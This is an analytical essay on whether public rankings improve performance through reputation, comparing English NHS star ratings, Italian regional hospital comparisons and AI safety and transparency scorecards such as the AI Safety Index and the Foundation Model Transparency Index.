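Bevan and Wilson's claim that the English system worked mainly through reputation is harder to support than the claim that it worked. Ministers called the 12 acute trusts with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Four of those six trusts had a better rating the following year, perhaps because of the shame or perhaps because they had new managers. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses.

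Bad ratings clearly hurt hospitals and their staff. In October 2004 the *Sun* newspaper ran a two-page attack on the chief executives of nine zero-rated hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Researchers who visited hospitals heard that nurses at one zero-rated trust had asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Low-rated trusts also said they found it harder to recruit. The damage to reputation clearly spread beyond the people whom ministers could dismiss, since these nurses were not going to lose their jobs over a star rating. But this evidence does not show that reputational damage shortened patients' waits.

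Health spending rose similarly in England and Wales, which largely rules out money as the whole explanation. Money may still have been necessary, since hospitals can respond to pressure more easily when they can afford extra staff and operations. The comparison with Wales cannot separate the effects of public grading, the threat of dismissal and rewards for success, because England introduced them together and applied them to every trust. Besley and colleagues estimate the effect of each waiting-time target, but do not separately estimate the effect of publishing the stars. They credit "targets combined with real sanctions for hospital chief executives". Bevan and Hamblin, who favour the reputation explanation, say that its importance relative to the threat to jobs "requires further research".

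Later events in Wales and Scotland are some evidence against the view that concern for reputation shortened waits in England. The London School of Economics' *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who writes that both countries had adopted English-style targets by 2005 and that waits then fell in each. The Health Foundation likewise links shorter waits in Scotland to clear targets and strong performance management. Neither account mentions public rankings of hospitals. If firm central management was enough to shorten waits in Scotland, it may also explain much of the fall in England.

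### Publicity without sackings in Italy

Italian regions run their own health services, and some have tried publicity without the threat of dismissal used in England. Bevan and colleagues compare three regions on the share of patients with a broken hip who have surgery within two days. Surgery that soon depends on good coordination and predicts how well patients recover.

Tuscany began comparing its local health authorities in 2006 and publishing the results online in December 2007. It gives no overall rank. Each authority gets a diagram like a dartboard, with its best results near the centre and colours from red to dark green. Managers and doctors meet twice a year to discuss the differences. The share of patients operated on within two days rose from below 30 per cent in 2006 to 45 per cent in 2008 and 70 per cent in 2015. In Marche, which did not publish its results and relied on professionals'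 good will, it rose only from 52 to 57 per cent between 2008 and 2015.

Tuscany tied its chief executives' pay to the results, so its record does not isolate the effect of reputation. Lombardy provides a better test. It introduced payment for performance in 2012 without publishing comparisons, and the share rose from 39 per cent in 2011 to 47 per cent in 2014. After it published the data, the share reached 57 per cent within a year. Publicity therefore seems to have produced an improvement that payment alone had not. But this is one measure in one region for one year, and the later rise may have been a delayed effect of the payments. Sabina Nuti, who co-wrote the paper, belongs to the institute that designed the Tuscan system.

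*Making governance work in the health care sector*, another comparison of Italian regions, is more cautious. It suggests that lasting improvement may require comparison with outside providers, but finds that most regions mixed several models of governance, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

Bevan and colleagues add a case from Zambia, where maternal deaths fell from 541 per 100,000 births in 2000 to 224 in 2015. Health officials there told an interviewer, unprompted, how much they disliked lagging behind other African countries in international statistics. One said, "No, Zimbabwe can't do better than us!" But many countries covered by the same statistics improved less, and Zambian officials had paid little attention to those statistics in the early 2000s, when foreign donors cared more about malaria and HIV.

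### England ranks its hospitals again

England returned to ranking NHS trusts in 2025, twenty years after the last star ratings. There seems to be no study yet of whether the new league tables have improved care. Research so far has dealt with how officials construct them. According to a digest by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), the Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identifies five problems in the latest results for acute trusts and concludes that the tables need a simpler and more consistent method to give a meaningful picture of performance.

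The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that NHS performance has stabilised under the Labour government, but that ministers' competing demands make it unlikely to achieve any of its goals. Labour took office a year before the rankings returned, so this limited improvement cannot simply be attributed to the rankings.

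## AI companies: safety scorecards

Nonprofits and university researchers now grade AI companies on safety and transparency. Unlike ministers in England, they cannot dismiss a chief executive or cut a budget, so their grades can only have an effect through companies' reputations or through readers such as customers, staff and lawmakers. In that respect, their scorecards are a purer test of Bevan and Wilson's claim than star ratings were.

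The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies letter grades. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has published four editions of the index since 2024. In early December, the latest edition on its home page was Summer 2026, published in July.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They look at how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities (risk assessment), benchmark results and real incidents (current harms), the rules the company publishes for handling dangerous models (safety frameworks), and its plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities (existential safety). The other two domains are governance, which includes whistleblower protection, and information sharing.

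Most of the evidence is public. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered what companies, researchers and journalists had published by 3 June, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not. Elon Musk's xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

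Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the domains they know best against a fixed standard, so every company could get an A. The experts decide how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domains, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and did not cover Mistral.

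| Company | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Score, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – |

A small difference in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03 points, though one sentence in the 2026 report still lists its grade as C+.

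The institute acknowledges that it cannot check what companies say about themselves, and that it struggles to tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure. This matters most for the companies ranked near the bottom. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published so little about governance that some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The institute also gives reviewers notes on Chinese regulation so that they do not judge Chinese companies by Western habits of voluntary disclosure.

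Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects. A company with a bad grade could reasonably object that the institute had marked it down for not joining a campaign.

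### Who has improved since 2024

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard graded six companies. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, Meta failed, and no other company got more than a D+. "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," said Max Tegmark, the institute's president.

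The weakest Welsh schools lost most when Wales abolished league tables, so if grades work on AI companies as the tables seem to have worked on schools, the companies at the bottom should have improved most. Meta fits this pattern, rising from an F in 2024 to a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026, with better marks for its safety framework and for sharing information. But the other four companies in the bottom five of December 2025 all got worse, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The bottom five lost an average of 0.24 points between December 2025 and July 2026, while the top three lost 0.04. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already described a growing gap between the leaders and the rest.

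The grades may still have had an effect, since the low scorers might have done even worse without them. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, which may have affected the scores. Meta's rise is equally hard to credit to the index. Meta and four other companies published new or fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and they might have done so without the index.

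The leaders kept their places while weakening an important promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. All four have since weakened or dropped the pledge, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B− in summer 2026. Reviewers praised the framework's detailed thresholds and outside reviews, which seem to have outweighed the lost promise.

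### An index of what companies disclose

Researchers based mainly at Stanford University produce a narrower scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It gives companies that build large general-purpose AI models one point for each of 100 disclosures, such as the size of the training data or the names of outside testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet.

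Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Getting companies to publish new facts is an achievement, but some of the points were easy to earn. Several companies, for example, gained credit by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data.

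The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 and left only nine unchanged. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points, about a third of the headline drop of 17.

The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when researchers approached them also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they can reveal facts that outsiders could not find. Ten of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted in 2025, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score, whereas English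 hospitals could not opt out of the star ratings.

Some of the decline was real. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 models, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to reach the top. This would fit Bevan and Fasolo's argument that people feel losses of reputation more keenly than gains. But similar scores are weak evidence of a shared motive, because copyright lawsuits and competition also give large companies reasons to hide the same things. Meta's score also halved in a year,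 which a company anxious about its rank would hardly have let happen.

The three top scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues take their scores as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. They also point out that business customers have more use for this information, since a firm that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. If these companies scored well because of their customers, they are an example of choice and competition more than of the fear of a bad reputation.

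### Rankings of models

Both indexes mainly grade companies' conduct. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the Safety Index grades do not certify how safely individual models perform. Tests of the models can produce a different ranking.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. The results differed widely between models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Some companies release both open-weight and closed models, as Wan and colleagues note of Mistral. Such a company's place in a ranking could depend on which model the testers chose.

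Even within the Safety Index, companies rank differently on different measures. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework and got an F for risk assessment, but it did better than reviewers expected on benchmarks, and its C− for current harms was well above Meta's D−. DeepSeek scored almost as high as OpenAI for transparency in 2025, at 32 against 35, though it gets a failing grade in the Safety Index. A company with a bad result on one scorecard can often point to a better one elsewhere, which makes any single ranking less threatening. English hospitals, by contrast, had one official rating, and newspapers ranked schools by one pass rate.

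### The four conditions

Bevan and his co-authors took from Hibbard's Wisconsin experiment the idea that reputational pressure needs a ranking that circulates widely, is easy for the public to understand, and is followed by later reports.

Both indexes are rankings. The Safety Index grades companies against a fixed standard, but it also lists them in order and reports which have moved up or down.

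It is harder to judge how widely the Safety Index circulates. National and international news organisations cover it, but no survey like the one in Wisconsin seems to have measured whether people remember which companies did badly. A story on a technology page may also have less effect than a report sent to people's homes.

Letter grades and scores out of 100 are easy to understand, but it is harder to see what produced them. The Safety Index has no fixed weights and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a company cannot calculate what would raise its grade, although the institute gives each company specific recommendations. Many of the transparency indicators, such as the overlap between training data and test questions, would mean little to most readers.

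The institute aims to publish twice a year, and 35 of its 37 indicators came from the previous edition, so companies know that more grades are coming and roughly what they will cover. Other scorecards are less dependable. AI Lab Watch, a project whose research the Safety Index uses, had not been updated for ten months when the Summer 2026 edition appeared.

The Safety Index thus meets three of the conditions fairly well and may meet the one about circulation. If the conditions were sufficient, most of the companies at the bottom should have started to improve, though seven months between editions may be too short to tell. The index does worse on the requirement Bevan added in 2010, that the information be reliable enough to withstand criticism from those it covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* notes that all the company scorecards it reviews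 are limited by a lack of information about what happens inside the companies. The scorecards, like the star ratings, also have no systematic audit to catch exaggeration.

### What follows a bad grade

The scorecards get press coverage, but it does not always single out the worst performers. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, led with the poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and The Independent named companies at both ends of the table. The headlines in July 2026 were mostly about the industry as a whole, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The summary of Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) named only the top scorer, Anthropic. This may be fair, since no company scored above a C+, but a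 company has less reason to be ashamed when the others are failing too.

The Transparency Index is the best record of how companies respond. Before publishing the 2025 scores, the researchers sent each company a draft and invited corrections. Companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each, which raised their scores by about ten points. The year before, some had set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Of the companies that declined to take part in 2025, one replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

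The index has also prompted disclosures about security. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Companies can also disclose their security measures without improving them.

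It is unclear whether any company has changed a safety policy, or lost customers or staff, because of a grade. There is better evidence for private testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. These developers acted on feedback without a public ranking, as some Wisconsin hospitals did after receiving private reports. However, the developers may have listened more carefully because the testers worked for governments.

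### Face-analysis companies that an audit named

Comparing companies included in a scorecard with similar ones left out would give better evidence. There seems to be no such study of AI safety scorecards. The closest is of an older kind of AI, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face.

The Gender Shades audit published the error rates of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, broken down by gender and skin type. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' products in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

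All three companies named in the audit improved. Raji and Buolamwini report that the companies' error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, misclassified 31.4 per cent and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

The differences are large, but the study is not a full difference-in-differences. Gender Shades had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so the comparison group has no earlier figure to subtract. Both companies might also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The auditors also chose which companies to name, and those companies may have been more willing to respond than the others.

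A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), strengthens the evidence that naming works but also suggests that the effect is narrow. By then auditors had also publicly named Amazon, and it had released an updated product. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between demographic groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. The paper suggests that public audits may lead companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors examine. Similarly, English ambulance services got faster mainly at the calls that counted towards their star ratings.
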